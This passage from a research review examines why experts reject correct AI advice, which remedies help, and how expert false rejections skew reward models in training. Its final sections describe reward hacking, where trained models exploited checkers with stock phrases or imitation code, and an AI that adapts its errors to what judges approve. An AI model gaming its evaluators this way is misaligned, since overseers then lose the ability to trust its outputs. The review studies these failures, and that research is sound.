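Experts recognise good work partly by how people usually do it. A correct but unusual answer, like AlphaGo's move 37, can look like a blunder to them, while a beginner may see nothing odd about it. We would therefore expect experts to reject unusual correct answers more often than novices do, but to accept conventional ones at least as readily.

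The Hanabi experiment comes closest to testing this. Experts disliked the unconventional program much more than novices did, but they were rating it as a partner, not deciding whether to accept its moves.

*Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines* (2022) found that when a machine's advice contradicted people, they were more likely to accept it if the machine's errors resembled typical human ones. This support is indirect because the experiments varied the machine's mistakes, not how it reached correct answers.

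Strange AI reasoning can't explain most of the medical results, because the ear doctors and dermatologists saw only a diagnosis or a rating, with no reasoning. It may matter more for proofs, computer code and long plans, where an expert judges the steps as well as the answer.

### Experts know something the machine doesn't

Experts have good reason to reject a machine's advice when they have relevant evidence it lacks, such as the clinical history that helped the radiologists. If this were the main reason they reject advice, most of their overrides would be correct, and they would override less often when they and the machine had the same information.

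There is good evidence that knowing more makes people accept less. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) found that staff who screen calls to a child-maltreatment hotline were less likely to follow an algorithm's recommendation when the risk score on their screen was wrong. *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (ASU News, 2026) describes a field experiment in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when researchers encouraged them to question an AI's recommendations.

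Private information can justify some rejections, but many of the rejections in other studies came from experts who had no extra evidence. The dermatologists had only the picture, and the professors of ear medicine had only a photograph of an eardrum. When the dermatologists kept an answer that the AI contradicted, they were right in 487 cases and wrong in 1,245, counting undecided ratings near the middle of the scale as wrong. At the IT help desk, workers rejected far more correct top suggestions than wrong ones.

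### What the pooled research says about expertise

The largest recent meta-analysis, *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, didn't test whether expertise makes aversion to machines stronger. The factors it compared included the share of women in each sample and whether participants came from an online work site. The closest to expertise was the share of adults with degrees in each country, which doesn't show whether a participant knew the task.

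Its main result does fit the tacit-knowledge explanation. People slightly preferred AI (by 0.20 standard deviations) when they saw it as highly capable and the task as needing little tailoring to the individual. They preferred humans (by 0.36) when they saw AI as equally capable but the task as needing more tailoring.

*Interaction Context is Key* (2025) pools 32 experiments, but they test ways to reduce aversion. Leffrang and colleagues cite a 2020 literature review by Jussupow and colleagues that lists greater expertise among the causes of aversion, but that review summarizes individual studies and does not pool their results. The most direct count is still the review of clinicians by Jackson and colleagues, in which experts agreed with AI less in five of ten studies.

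Only two of the seven explanations are specific to machines: that experts punish a machine's errors more than a person's, and that they think machines lack tacit knowledge. Overconfidence, private information and having more reasons would also make an expert resist a human adviser. Responsibility could make experts more or less willing to accept advice from any adviser, though the recent legal research concerns AI. An unfamiliar route could also put experts off work by a person from another tradition, but machines that learn without human examples are especially likely to take one.

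| Explanation | What it predicts | Main evidence | Strength as an account of why experts reject more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts have more reasons of their own | Equal discounting of people and machines | National security professionals discounted both | Moderate; nobody has measured the reasons |
| Experts are overconfident | Raising confidence increases rejection | An easier target raised confidence and lowered use of the model | Good for people in general, mixed for experts |
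| Experts punish a machine's errors | A sharper fall in trust after a machine's error than a person's | Dietvorst and colleagues found it; Leffrang and colleagues did not | Weak; nobody compared experts with novices |
| Experts think machines lack tacit knowledge | Acceptance depends on what the machine recommends | Investment experts followed negative AI advice but not positive | Moderate, but from one field and without novices |
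| Experts must answer for the decision | More rejection when others are watching | A mathematical model and IT workers' interviews; mock juries punish disagreement with AI | Weak, and liability points the other way for radiologists |
| The route is unfamiliar | Experts reject unusual correct answers but accept usual ones | Hanabi experts disliked only the unconventional partner | Plausible but barely tested |
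| Experts know something the machine doesn't | Most overrides are right | Hotline staff resisted wrong scores; dermatologists were mostly wrong to hold out | Good for some overrides, poor for tasks with shared information |

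## What helps experts accept good advice without accepting bad advice?

Many remedies for under-reliance make people accept more advice without helping them tell good advice from bad, so they help only if the advice is good enough. If the trained tutors had become as accepting as the non-tutors, they would have rejected 11% of the AI's correct verdicts instead of 18%, but accepted 80% of its wrong ones instead of 70%. This would have raised their accuracy by almost four percentage points with an AI that is right 80% of the time, but lowered it by one or two points with an AI that is right half the time.

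Researchers often don't check both whether people reject good advice and whether they accept bad advice. Only 13 of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed analysed correct and incorrect AI advice separately. Reviews of cognitive bias in work with AI mostly recommend remedies without evaluating whether they work, according to *Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems*.

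### Letting people adjust the answer

The best-known way to make people more willing to use a model is to let them adjust its forecasts. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016), 288 people in a university laboratory predicted high school students' percentiles on a maths test. They knew that a statistical model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Before starting, they chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus. Only 32% chose the model if they had to use its forecasts unchanged, compared with 76% if they could adjust each one by up to 10 percentiles.

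People were more willing to use a model when they could adjust its forecasts even slightly. In a second experiment, with 816 online workers, 47% chose the model when they couldn't change its forecasts, 71% when they could adjust them by 10 or 5 percentiles, and 68% when they could adjust them by only 2. Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, found much the same among 280 online volunteers who predicted bicycle rentals. In that study, 51% chose the model when it was fixed and 74% when they could adjust it.

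Letting people adjust forecasts also made them more willing to use forecasts from another person, not just from a model. In a study by Dietvorst and colleagues, it raised the share who chose the other person's forecasts from 21% to 41%.

These participants became more accurate because the model was better than they were. They committed to using it before seeing any of its forecasts, so they could not choose to use only the good ones. Someone who can move a forecast by only 2 percentiles can't correct a serious mistake.

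People who can make larger corrections may not make them where they are needed. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) gave 292 people, mostly students, the same kind of task but let them adjust the recommendations as much as they liked. Participants were less likely to adjust the recommendations with the largest errors, and when they did, they tended to make smaller changes. Even so, being able to adjust the recommendations raised the share of choices favouring the algorithm over an equally accurate person by seven percentage points from 66%.

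### Limiting the number of overrides

Employers' usual problem is that their staff can override the algorithm as often as they like. *A Simple Solution to Improving Human Supervision of Algorithms* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment with 553 workers at a Chinese company with more than 59,000 smart vending machines. An AI decided how much of each product to restock. Some workers couldn't override it, some could do so freely, and some could reduce the order for at most two products per machine.

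When workers could override freely, inventory fell by 1.95%, but sales also fell by 1.19%. When their overrides were limited, inventory fell by 1.28% without harm to sales, because workers chose better products to override. The gains were largest among experienced workers.

The limit could have worked without making anyone better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The hypothetical strict radiologist from the first section rejected 517 of the AI's 1,000 answers, of which only 42 were wrong. If the radiologist could reject only 20 answers and picked the least convincing, about six of those would be wrong. The share of rejections that were correct would rise from 8% to 30%, and total errors would fall from 483 to 58, still slightly more than the 50 errors from accepting everything. A fixed limit would also do harm on a day when the AI needed many corrections.

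An employer could instead allow more overrides where staff tend to have information the AI lacks. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* describes an experiment at a car-parts retailer in which merchants' overrides reduced profits overall but improved on the tool's decisions for products whose sales were still growing. Zhao and colleagues also found larger gains for such products.

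People also differ in how well they use overrides. In Angelova, Dobbie and Yang's *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, 90% of bail judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most judges' overrides were no better than random. An organisation that tracked how overrides turned out could let people with a good record override more often.

### Showing the AI's track record and confidence

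*The Role of Expectations and Explicit Accuracy Information* found that people use advice more when they are told how accurate its source is, whether the source is an algorithm, a human expert or a combination of the two. People also make more use of sources that are more accurate. In one study reviewed by Jackson and colleagues, sharing an AI's performance figures increased clinicians' trust. None of the 45 studies in the review gave clinicians feedback on their own performance with the AI, although this might be the most direct way to correct an expert's overconfidence.

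The most useful feedback would cover cases where experts disagreed with the AI, because it would show them how often overriding it had improved the outcome. But a single overall figure would only make experts more or less willing to accept advice in general. To help them tell good advice from bad, the feedback would have to show the kinds of case in which their judgment tends to be better than the AI's.

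A confidence display can do something similar for each case, provided the AI's confidence is *well calibrated*, meaning that answers it gives with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. Suppose the AI is right on 98% of the 900 questions where it is confident and on 68% of the 100 where it is not. Accepting every answer would produce 50 errors. If the expert is right 80% of the time on both kinds of question, following the AI only when it is confident would produce 38. If the AI showed 98% confidence on all 1,000 questions, the expert could not identify the 100 doubtful ones, and following the AI whenever it was confident would again produce 50 errors.

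Poor calibration can also lead an expert to the wrong decision in a particular case. Suppose an AI reports 90% confidence but is right only 70% of the time. An expert who is right 80% of the time and believes the reported figure will defer to the AI when they disagree, thinking it has a 69% chance of being right, although the true chance is 37%.

Only two studies in the review tested such displays on clinicians. In one, showing the AI's certainty improved diagnoses overall, but clinicians did worse when the displayed certainty was high, possibly because they checked less carefully. The quiz players also chose poorly between AIs that disagreed when they relied on confidence scores.

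### Advice before or after a first judgment

People who see the AI's answer first have no answer of their own to defend. In the first experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, people who saw each of the model's forecasts before giving their own made forecasts about 8 percentiles from the model's on average, compared with about 19 for people who never saw them. In one study reviewed by Jackson and colleagues, clinicians performed better when the advice came before their own answer than when it came after.

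People who are given advice may stop making their own judgments. In Catalonia, Spain, officials first see a system called RisCanvi's assessment of whether a prisoner will reoffend, then confirm or change it. According to *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, they agree with it 96.8% of the time, although only 18% of the prisoners it predicts will reoffend actually do. Much of that agreement could still be justified if most assessments are of low risk, since the 18% doesn't cover those.

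Asking for the expert's judgment first also makes agreement more informative. Suppose an expert who is right 80% of the time and an AI that is right 95% of the time answer a yes-or-no question independently. When they agree, they are right about 99% of the time. If the expert simply copies the AI, their agreement is no more reliable than the AI alone. A hospital could therefore collect both answers separately and send only the disagreements to another doctor. This would use the expert's knowledge without asking the expert to decide how much to trust the AI.

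### Explanations

An explanation could help experts tell good advice from bad by exposing a bad argument behind a wrong answer, but it could also make a wrong answer more persuasive. In the review by Jackson and colleagues, explanations improved clinicians' performance with AI in five of 13 studies, made no difference in six and reduced it in two.

Two of the studies found that explanations increased acceptance of correct advice, and three found that they made people more likely to accept wrong advice. One study found both, as we would expect if explanations lowered people's threshold for accepting any advice. More encouragingly, two other studies found that explanations reduced clinicians' trust in wrong advice, though clinicians may still accept advice they trust less.

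Explanations of a particular decision worked better than descriptions of how the AI performs or works in general. This may be why Bohlen and colleagues found little effect when they showed participants graphs of how weather and time of day affected their model's predictions. Of those who saw the graphs, 64% chose the model, compared with 60% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

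Experts may use explanations differently from novices. In one study, explanations helped experts but not non-experts when the AI's confidence in its recommendation was low. But in another, the experts who found explanations useful performed worse. The quiz players saw an explanation with every answer, but they chose best when they could check the answers against their own knowledge.

### An AI that sometimes gives no advice

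Experts may also become more receptive if the AI advises them less often. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had 455 online volunteers make eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card. Each decision had two good options and several bad ones. Participants chose an option, usually saw advice from an AI, and could then change their choice.

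Wolczynski and colleagues gave one group an AI that advised on every decision. They told the other group that their AI would advise only when it judged its input to be useful. In fact, the researchers randomly chose two of the third to sixth decisions for it to abstain on. On the last two decisions, the AI recommended a good option that the participant hadn't chosen, and the researchers counted how many participants switched to it.

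| | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| People who felt expert | 38.2% switched | 53.3% switched |
| Everyone else | 73.4% switched | 68.1% switched |

The effect of abstention differed significantly between the two rows, although the small drop in the second row could be due to chance. The "experts" were the 115 people who rated their own financial skills highest, not finance professionals. The effect did not detectably depend on participants' actual accuracy, so abstention seems to work on people who consider themselves experts, whether or not they are.

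Letting the AI sometimes abstain seems mainly to have prevented a decline in how often people accepted its advice. Among people who felt they were experts and had first chosen a bad option, acceptance fell from 57% to 41% over the experiment when the AI always advised, but rose slightly, from 61% to 67%, when it sometimes abstained.

Wolczynski and colleagues suggest that confident people get tired of comparing the AI's advice with their own judgment. People whose AI sometimes abstained did report less mental effort, but the researchers estimate that this raised acceptance by only 2.3 percentage points, a small part of the 15-point difference. The constant advice may also have annoyed people. In cases where the selective AI abstained, the AI that always gave advice recommended a different good option, even to people who had already chosen well. Wolczynski and colleagues found no link between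 the number of disagreements and later acceptance, but they had few self-described experts to test this on.

The experiment can't show whether abstention also increases false acceptances, because the AI never gave wrong advice. Rejecting its advice was also harmless for anyone who had already chosen a good option. A real system would withhold its least reliable advice, which should reduce false acceptances directly. But this may not help when the AI is more accurate than the expert, because even its doubtful answers may be better than the expert's. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* reports a simulation in which hiding poor predictions helped when the human was more accurate than the AI, but showing every prediction was better when the AI was more accurate.

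### Giving the AI and the expert different work

Hospitals can also avoid asking doctors to weigh an AI's opinion against their own. In a 2025 editorial, Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard and Eric Topol of Scripps Research proposed three ways of dividing the work, which RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* describes:

- **AI first:** the AI prepares the case, for example by summarising the patient's records, and the radiologist interprets the scan.
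- **Doctor first:** the radiologist interprets the scan, and the AI drafts the report and suggests follow-up.
- **Case allocation:** the AI handles some cases alone, the radiologist handles others alone, and they share the rest.

A calculation by Agarwal and colleagues, in which radiologists read only the cases the AI was unsure about, supports case allocation. But it used experimental readings, and Rajpurkar and Topol themselves call for pilot programmes in real clinics.

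Having experts and the AI read cases separately may not be enough to keep the experts from discounting the AI. In the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD breast-screening trial, the AI served as an additional reader, but radiologists made the final decisions and seldom recalled women whom only the AI had flagged.

The main objection to case allocation is that nobody checks the cases the AI handles alone, so if it wrongly clears a patient with cancer, no radiologist can catch the mistake. The law may also limit such arrangements. *Beyond Automation* explains that the EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively and override them where appropriate. The oversight must be proportionate to the system's risk and autonomy, which doesn't clearly require a person to review every case.

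Random checks would partly answer the objection. Suppose an AI clears 10,000 X-rays and 50 of those decisions are wrong. If radiologists recheck 500 at random and recognise every error they see, they have a 92% chance of finding at least one. That would show that the AI makes mistakes, but the radiologists would still miss about 47 of the 50 patients who were wrongly cleared. Checking every case would find more of them, but radiologists would also overrule some correct decisions, as even the most experienced readers did in the mammogram experiment.

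### Which remedies have been tested on experts?

The remedies with the largest effects on acceptance have been tested mostly on students and online volunteers. The table shows who took part in the studies of each remedy.

| Remedy | Who took part | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Adjustable forecasts | Students and online volunteers | Many more people chose the model, but they were less likely to adjust its worst forecasts |
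| Limited overrides | Vending machine workers | Lower inventory without lost sales |
| Stating the AI's accuracy | Clinicians, in a study of trust | Trust rose |
| Showing confidence | Clinicians, in two studies | Better diagnoses overall in one, but worse when the AI was very certain |
| Advice before judgment | Clinicians, in one study | Better performance |
| Explanations | Clinicians, in 13 studies of performance | Mixed results |
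| Abstention | Online volunteers, some of whom felt expert | More acceptance among those who felt expert; wrong advice not tested |
| Case allocation | Radiologists, whose readings went into a calculation | Fewer harmful decisions and less reading time, if hospitals followed the calculated rule |

Limiting overrides has the best evidence from real work, and it helped experienced workers most. But mistakes in restocking a vending machine are much easier to correct than a missed cancer, so a hospital would need its own trial before limiting how often doctors can overrule an AI. Adjustable forecasts also need to be tested on professionals. Dietvorst and colleagues wrote that research with professional forecasters would be especially informative, since forecasters who have information the model lacks may need to make larger changes than the study's participants were allowed to make.

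## What happens to AI training when experts reject correct outputs?

A doctor who turns down correct advice may harm one patient. An expert who turns down correct outputs during an AI's training can change how the AI answers everyone. Developers commonly train on such verdicts through *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, which has three steps:

1. The AI produces two or more outputs for the same request, and an expert picks the better one or grades each of them.
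2. The developer trains a second program, the *reward model*, to predict the experts' verdicts. It gives every output a score.
3. The AI produces many more outputs, the reward model scores them, and the developer adjusts the AI to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

False rejections enter training at the first step, when experts judge the AI's outputs. If experts keep rejecting a certain kind of correct output, the reward model learns to give that kind low scores, and the AI learns to avoid producing it.

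A few experts can have a wide influence this way. For each of 7,034 medical questions in *ClinAlign* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), three physicians chose the better of two AI answers. GPT-5.1 turned each majority verdict into a checklist for a good answer, and physicians corrected the checklists. Training a small model on them raised its score on a difficult health test from 5.2% to 22.9%. The researchers and physicians then condensed the checklists into 119 principles, which GPT-5.1 used to write checklists for another 16,872 questions. The work took 111 physicians about 632 hours. Any habit those physicians shared could have carried over into the checklists for questions they never saw.

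### Random error and systematic rejection

Reward models usually rest on the Bradley-Terry formula, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. The formula links the gap between two outputs' scores to how often judges prefer one to the other. If experts prefer the better answer with probability p, the reward model learns a gap of

log(p/(1 − p))

in natural logarithms. At p = 0.7 the gap is 0.85 in favour of the better answer. At p = 0.5 it is zero, and at p = 0.4 it is −0.41, so the AI learns to give the worse answer.

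Random mistakes shrink the gap but don't reverse it unless they flip more than half of all verdicts. Suppose experts would prefer the better answer 90% of the time, but slips of attention reverse a fifth of their verdicts. They will then appear to prefer it 74% of the time, and the gap will fall from 2.20 to 1.05. The AI still learns to favor the better answer, but from a weaker signal. Systematic rejection, however, can reverse the gap for one kind of output even if the experts judge everything else well.

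Adding experts helps with random mistakes but can make systematic rejection worse. If three experts vote independently and each favors the correct output with probability p, a majority vote raises a p of 0.7 to 0.78 but lowers a p of 0.4 to 0.35. In the second case, the gap in log-odds grows from −0.41 to −0.61, in the wrong direction. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) similarly warns about working conditions that push many raters the same way.

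Developers can also estimate how reliable each rater is. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) describes methods that can even reverse the verdicts of a rater who is consistently wrong. But these methods judge raters partly by comparing them with each other, so if most experts reject unfamiliar work, the few who accept it will look unreliable.

### How a better method can lose

A hypothetical example shows what this could do to an AI that can solve problems in two ways.

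| | Unfamiliar method | Familiar method |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs that are right | 95% | 80% |
| Correct outputs that experts reject | 35% | 5% |
| Wrong outputs that experts accept | 15% | 30% |
| Outputs that experts approve | 62.5% | 82% |

Experts approve 65% of the unfamiliar method's correct outputs and 15% of its wrong ones, so they approve 62.5% of its outputs overall (0.95 × 0.65 + 0.05 × 0.15). They approve 82% of the familiar method's outputs. Training for approval therefore favours the familiar method, and if the AI switches to it completely, its wrong answers rise from 5% to 20%. A developer who tracked only approval would see it rise by almost 20 points and think the AI had improved. Training would favour the unfamiliar method only if experts rejected less than about 14.5% of its correct outputs.

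With either method, the experts in this example approve correct outputs far more often than wrong ones. A developer who tested them on one method at a time would find their verdicts informative, and could easily miss that the verdicts mislead when the AI has to choose between methods.

A developer who knew the experts' error rates could correct for them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests correcting for bias by modelling how raters behave and working backwards. Here, that means subtracting the approval rate for wrong outputs from the overall approval rate, then dividing by the difference between the approval rates for correct and wrong outputs. For the unfamiliar method, this is (0.625 − 0.15)/(0.65 − 0.15), which recovers the true share of correct outputs, 95%. But measuring the error rates requires outputs that someone already knows to be right or wrong,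 and these become scarce once an AI works on problems its overseers can't solve.

### Training with a checker that rejects correct answers

Researchers have tested the effect of false rejections mostly with automatic checkers, whose mistakes they can control. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to add and subtract decimal numbers, using a checker that rejected some correct answers. The false rejections delayed learning but did little lasting harm. When the checker rejected correct answers in a common mathematical format, the models dropped the format and ended up about as accurate as with a perfect checker. When it rejected correct answers written in English, one model switched to Chinese.

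This is reassuring only if the AI has another equally accurate way to answer. Writing a sum in Chinese doesn't make it any less correct. But in the two-method example, the AI can avoid the rejections only by using the less accurate method.

False rejections in ordinary use can also do some lasting damage. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of faulty checkers. In one study, 38.5% of about 226,000 rejected answers were correct, and most of these were rejected over language, formatting or notation. A model trained with such errors scored 51.8, compared with 54.5 when researchers repaired the errors.

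An average error rate can hide a much higher rate on hard problems. In another study in the review, an AI checker without an answer key rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, but only 0.6% for the easiest quarter. If human experts follow the same pattern, training on their verdicts will discourage correct answers most on the hardest problems, where AI could help the most.

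### Do experts reject correct work because it is unusual?

Commentators took AlphaGo's move 37 for a mistake, but experts who grade mathematical proofs seem more open to unusual work. For *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), at least two specialists graded each AI-written proof. One AI solved a problem about random processes with a new approach that differed from the human solution, and the referees accepted the proof and were impressed by it. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared an automatic grader's marks with those of human experts and found that the automatic grader sometimes marked unconventional but correct solutions too harshly.

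A referee can check a proof line by line, even when the idea behind it is strange. Experts can't check a business plan or a treatment recommendation that way, so they have to rely more on whether it resembles good work they have seen before.

*The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) tried to prevent excessive strictness by telling judges which omissions were acceptable and letting them abstain if a proof was beyond their expertise or too convoluted. Abstaining keeps judges from wrongly rejecting a proof they can't follow, but it also leaves the AI with no feedback on that proof. Training may therefore not reward a correct proof that uses an unfamiliar method.

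### Do experts mark work down because an AI made it?

*AI Adoption by Human Experts* (Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich, 2026) reports a study in which 372 Danish primary care physicians read patient cases and estimated the chance of a urinary tract infection. They then saw a test result and revised their estimates. Some read that the result came from a urine dipstick, others that it came from an AI tool. Both had the same stated accuracy, giving a positive result for 80% of infected patients and a negative result for 60% of uninfected patients. The physicians revised their estimates 41% less when the result came from the AI tool, and about a third of them practically ignored the tool.

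The physicians had used dipsticks for years, while the AI tool was new to them, so they may have discounted its results more because it was unfamiliar than because it was AI. If so, the experiment is a fairly close match for the two-method example. Their caution also did some harm, because they gave too little weight to negative AI results in particular and so prescribed more antibiotics.

People also rate finished work lower when they think an AI made it. In the translation study *Human or machine?*, participants gave texts labeled as AI work an average of 12.35 points out of 15, compared with 13.67 for texts labeled as human work. *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (2025) reports that 1,026 engineers rated a programmer's competence 9% lower when they thought the programmer had used AI, even though the code was identical. But they were rating the programmer, and an engineer could think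 less of a colleague and still approve the code.

Blind ratings can look like stronger evidence of bias than they are. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, Franke Föyen, Zapel and colleagues (2025) asked 43 Swedish mental health clinicians to compare unlabelled advice from GPT-4 and from experts' newspaper columns. The clinicians rated GPT-4's advice at least as highly as the experts' and couldn't tell who had written what. Yet they gave the advice they believed was human 3.75 out of 5 for scientific quality, and the advice they believed was artificial only 2.93. They could have been prejudiced against AI, but they could equally have disliked an answer first and then guessed that an AI had written it. Researchers would have to assign the labels at random to find out which came first.

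Other studies found no penalty, or the opposite. *Real World Human-LLM Interactions* (Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues, 2026) found that physicians were about equally satisfied with AI answers whether or not they knew the source (p = 0.90). The study had only five physicians, who judged different questions in the two conditions, so it could have missed a modest difference.

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,339 Greek teachers graded a student's exercise that already had a wrong mark of 5 out of 10. The exercise showed which answers were correct, so teachers could work out the proper mark. When the student deserved an 8, teachers' marks were 22% further from it if they thought an AI rather than a colleague had given the 5. That figure comes from a regression, and the raw averages differ by only 14%. When the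 student deserved a 2, it made no detectable difference who they thought had given the 5. These teachers deferred to the AI, but they still gave correct work too little credit. Experts who check an AI judge's grades might likewise fail to correct its rejections of correct outputs.

Replacing the experts with AI judges doesn't remove the label effect. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), six AI reviewers rated 150 research papers that carried different statements about how the authors had used AI. All six gave lower average ratings when the statement credited AI with all the work, though not when it mentioned only assistance.

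A dislike of AI may matter less in training than these results suggest. Experts usually compare two outputs that both came from an AI. If an expert lowers both scores by the same amount, the gap between them stays the same, and so does what the reward model learns. The AI label matters more when experts compare AI work with human work. In GDPval, a test of AI on professional tasks, experts see the two pieces of work unlabelled, according to the research group Epoch AI. Removing the label doesn't always hide the source, since the three evaluators in *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a study of advice on medicines, could reliably spot ChatGPT's answers. Removing it also doesn't hide an unfamiliar method, which experts can see in the work itself.

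### Experts and lay readers would train different AIs

Developers can also collect judgments from ordinary users, whose preferences often differ from experts'. In a study by Lyu and colleagues, physicians agreed with the original users' choices only 60–64% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, compared 28 writers from leading US writing programmes with 516 college-educated general readers. Both groups read pairs of short passages in the style of a famous author, one by a trained writer and one by an AI, without knowing which was which. Some of the AI passages came from ordinary models following instructions, and others from a model that the researchers had trained further on that author's complete works. The reported odds ratios for writing quality imply these choices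 and reward gaps:

| | Trained writers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the ordinary AI's passage | 27% | 57% |
| Reward gap in favour of the ordinary AI | −1.02 | +0.30 |
| Chose the further-trained AI's passage | 58% | 70% |
| Reward gap in favour of the further-trained AI | +0.31 | +0.85 |

A reward model based on the writers' verdicts would have steered an AI away from the ordinary models' prose, while one based on the general readers' verdicts would have steered it towards that prose. Nobody can say which group was right, because there is no agreed test of literary quality. The writers disliked prose with recognisable AI habits such as clichés, but when further training removed those habits, they too preferred the AI's prose, so their verdicts reflected more than hostility to AI. They also agreed with each other much more than the general readers did, so their verdicts would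 give a reward model a clearer standard to learn.

### When the answer key is wrong

Experts also influence training through the questions and answers they write. *HLE-Verified* (2026) examines errors in Humanity's Last Exam, a test that specialists wrote for AI. It cites an estimate by the research organisation FutureHouse that about 30% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers are probably wrong. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), physicists re-examined physics answers and found that faulty questions, reference solutions and grading had hidden how close leading models were to full marks on several tests. Training an AI on such material would penalise correct answers.

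Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) measured this harm directly in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*. They studied a test in which an AI calculates medical risk scores from patients' notes, and found that at least 27% of the reference answers were probably wrong or impossible to work out. These answers made leading models look 16 to 23 percentage points less accurate than they were. On cases that physicians had worked out themselves, a model trained on recalculated answers was 13.5 percentage points more accurate than one trained on the original answers.

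This is good evidence that an AI gets worse when its correct answers are marked wrong during training. It isn't evidence against experts, because GPT-4 helped produce the faulty answers, which physicians helped identify.

Experts often disagree with one another. Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases in HealthBench, a large set of graded AI answers to health questions, according to *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026). In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), agreement among mental health experts was as low as 0.087 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and they disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. A reward model trained on such ratings would learn the raters' personal approaches along with any real differences in quality.

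Inconsistent verdicts can also follow a pattern. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues removed the least consistent raters from existing training data (*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, 2026), the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that reward models can exaggerate small biases in the data, so even a mild habit of rejecting correct outputs could have a large effect on the AI.

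### The case for a sceptical overseer

Perhaps an overseer should reject many correct outputs. People can save a rejected output and review it later, but an approved output that causes a disaster may do irreversible damage. The rule for accepting advice also applies here. If a false acceptance is 19 times as bad as a false rejection, the overseer should be at least 95% sure that an output is correct before approving it.

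Training experiments give this argument some support. Egashira and colleagues' checker wrongly accepted any answer containing the word "python". It made few such errors at first because the model being trained rarely used the word, but the model then learned to write imitation computer code with an arbitrary number at the end. Gupta and Joshi report that its accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% after training with a perfect checker. A model can learn to exploit false acceptances like these, but it learns to avoid answers that the checker wrongly rejects.

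The difference in harm between false acceptances and false rejections is smaller when the errors are random. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) covers programming tasks with deliberately unreliable checkers. In results that Gupta and Joshi cite, models scored 14.6 when most errors were false acceptances and 16.0 when most were false rejections, with the checkers equally informative overall. Models scored 20.8 with a perfect checker, so both kinds of error lowered scores substantially.

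Overseers can easily become stricter, but they then reject more good work. In *SoundnessBench* (2026), AI judges caught about 35% of unsound research proposals with ordinary instructions and 85% when told to be harsh, but the harsh instructions also made them reject many more sound proposals. Whether harsher judging is an improvement depends on how much worse it is to accept an unsound proposal than to reject a sound one.

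The difference in harm between false acceptances and false rejections doesn't justify the experts' judgments in the two-method example, however. Out of 1,000 outputs from each method, they wrongly accept 7.5 and wrongly reject 332.5 with the unfamiliar method, and wrongly accept 60 and wrongly reject 40 with the familiar one. If a false rejection counts as one unit of harm and a false acceptance as 20, the total harm is 482.5 units for the unfamiliar method and 1,240 for the familiar one. The total is lower for the unfamiliar method whenever a false acceptance is more than about 5.6 times as bad as a false rejection.

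A sceptic should therefore want the AI to use the unfamiliar method, even if experts keep rejecting a third of its correct outputs. Training instead favours the familiar method because it rewards approval, and a wrong output that experts approve earns the same reward as a correct one. High stakes justify a strict threshold for both methods, but not extra doubt about one just because it is unfamiliar.

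The sceptic can still reply that nobody knows the unfamiliar method is right 95% of the time. If experts established that figure on easy problems, the method may do much worse on hard ones, and its mistakes may be more dangerous. This objection is serious when the AI might be misleading its overseers.

### Why advice experiments may not carry over

In the experiments on advice, the adviser was honest. Its mistakes were ordinary errors or ones researchers had planted, as in the trial by Qazi and colleagues, and it didn't adapt them to the reader. Training for approval does adapt an AI's mistakes to its judges, even if the AI doesn't intend to deceive anyone. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which an AI judge tended to approve answers that opened with a stock phrase about reasoning. After another model was trained for this judge's approval, 94% of that model's outputs consisted of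 the phrase "Thought Process:".

False acceptance rates may therefore be much higher in oversight than in advice experiments. Suppose an expert accepts 15% of wrong outputs. If an AI could produce ten independent wrong outputs and predict the expert's response to each, it would have an 80% chance of finding at least one the expert would accept. Stronger systems may also make mistakes that are harder to see. In another study in the review, an AI checker's success at catching wrong outputs fell from 68% to 17% as the AI producing them became more capable, though these figures may not hold for human checkers.

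Approval ratings can also fail to reflect qualities that overseers don't check. In Ben Shitrit and colleagues' study, physicians' satisfaction was unrelated to whether the AI's citations were accurate. Training an AI on those ratings would do little to reward accurate citations.

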